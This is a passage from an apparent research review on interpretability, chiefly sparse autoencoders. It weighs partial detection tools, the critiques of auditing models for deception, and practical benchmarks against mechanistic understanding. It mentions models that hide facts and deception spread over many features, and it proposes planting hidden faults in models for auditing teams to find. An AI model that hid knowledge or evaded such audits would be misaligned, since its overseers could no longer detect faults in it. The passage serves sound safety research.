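The most practical reply is that a complete list is unnecessary. As Wiblin summarised Neel Nanda's view after an interview in 2025, a tool that picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other safety methods. Taken literally, these figures give an 81% chance of detecting a given concept on one occasion. Checking repeatedly would raise this towards 90%, but no further, because the tool would miss the remaining tenth of concepts every time, and other methods would have to cover them.

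*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* questions how auditing random parts of a model could reveal deception. This objection is strongest if deception is spread over many specialised features, since a random sample would probably miss most of them. It is weaker against a targeted search, such as comparing a model before and after suspicious training.

### Practical tests or deeper understanding

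Many researchers now think performance on practical tasks should decide which methods to pursue. Wu and colleagues call benchmarks like AxBench necessary for progress. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only when those fail. Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of their results on harmful requests. They argue that if the method were a large advance, tasks where it beats simpler ones should be easier to find.

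Past work on sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes supports testing them against strong baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simple baseline. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes their negative results more convincing.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to decide between explanations that are hard to tell apart. A model might give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it is hiding one, and a probe could predict wrong answers well without distinguishing the two causes. One reply to Nanda and colleagues adds that the most important scientific breakthroughs were nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses.

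Practical tests can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but objects that it gives researchers no way to notice when a test task no longer reflects the real goal. The aims of understanding and practical usefulness do not always conflict. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where understanding led to better models, including vision transformers that were improved after researchers discovered what some of their tokens were doing.

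The benchmarks are a fair test of detecting or steering a named concept, and simpler methods have mostly outperformed sparse autoencoders on them. They are much weaker evidence about discovery, because someone has to name the concepts before the test begins. Researchers could test discovery by planting hidden faults in a model and asking several teams to find them, giving only some teams a sparse autoencoder. The teams would need equal time and good alternative tools, and some of the faults should appear only in a narrow setting.
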